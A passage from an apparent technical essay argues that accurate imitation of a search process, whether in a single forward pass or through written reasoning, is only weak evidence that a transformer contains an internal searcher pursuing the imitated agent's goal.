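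The argument that an accurate imitator must contain a searcher supports only a much weaker conclusion. If a network matches a search on new problems, and every method of reasonable size needs at least fifty dependent steps to solve them, the network must do at least fifty dependent steps. Those steps could belong to the original search, a different search or a calculation that compares no candidates. Accurate prediction in one pass is therefore weak evidence for a searcher, especially on problems that are familiar or need little memory.

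### What holds for a model that reasons in text

Written reasoning strengthens the searcher argument because it lets the model do the serial work that the argument's second premise requires. If the model reliably solves large, new instances of a P-complete search, and TC0 is smaller than P, the network and its text together must be doing more serial work than one pass allows. But that work need not be the agent's search. A model asked to predict a strong Nim player could write out the XOR rule even if the player had searched through every line of play.

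The shortcut argument is correct that some of this work happens in the text when the model is an ordinary transformer. Looped and latent-reasoning models are exceptions to its fourth premise. Even an ordinary transformer can do part of the search without writing it out, because it can run several rounds of greedy selection before it produces the next token.

A written search also doesn't show whose goal it serves. If the model continues a chess player's reasoning, the text can contain a real search for a winning move while the network only predicts what that player would write next. Reinforcement learning that rewards the final result can change this, because it selects for reasoning that achieves the result, whether or not a person would have written it.
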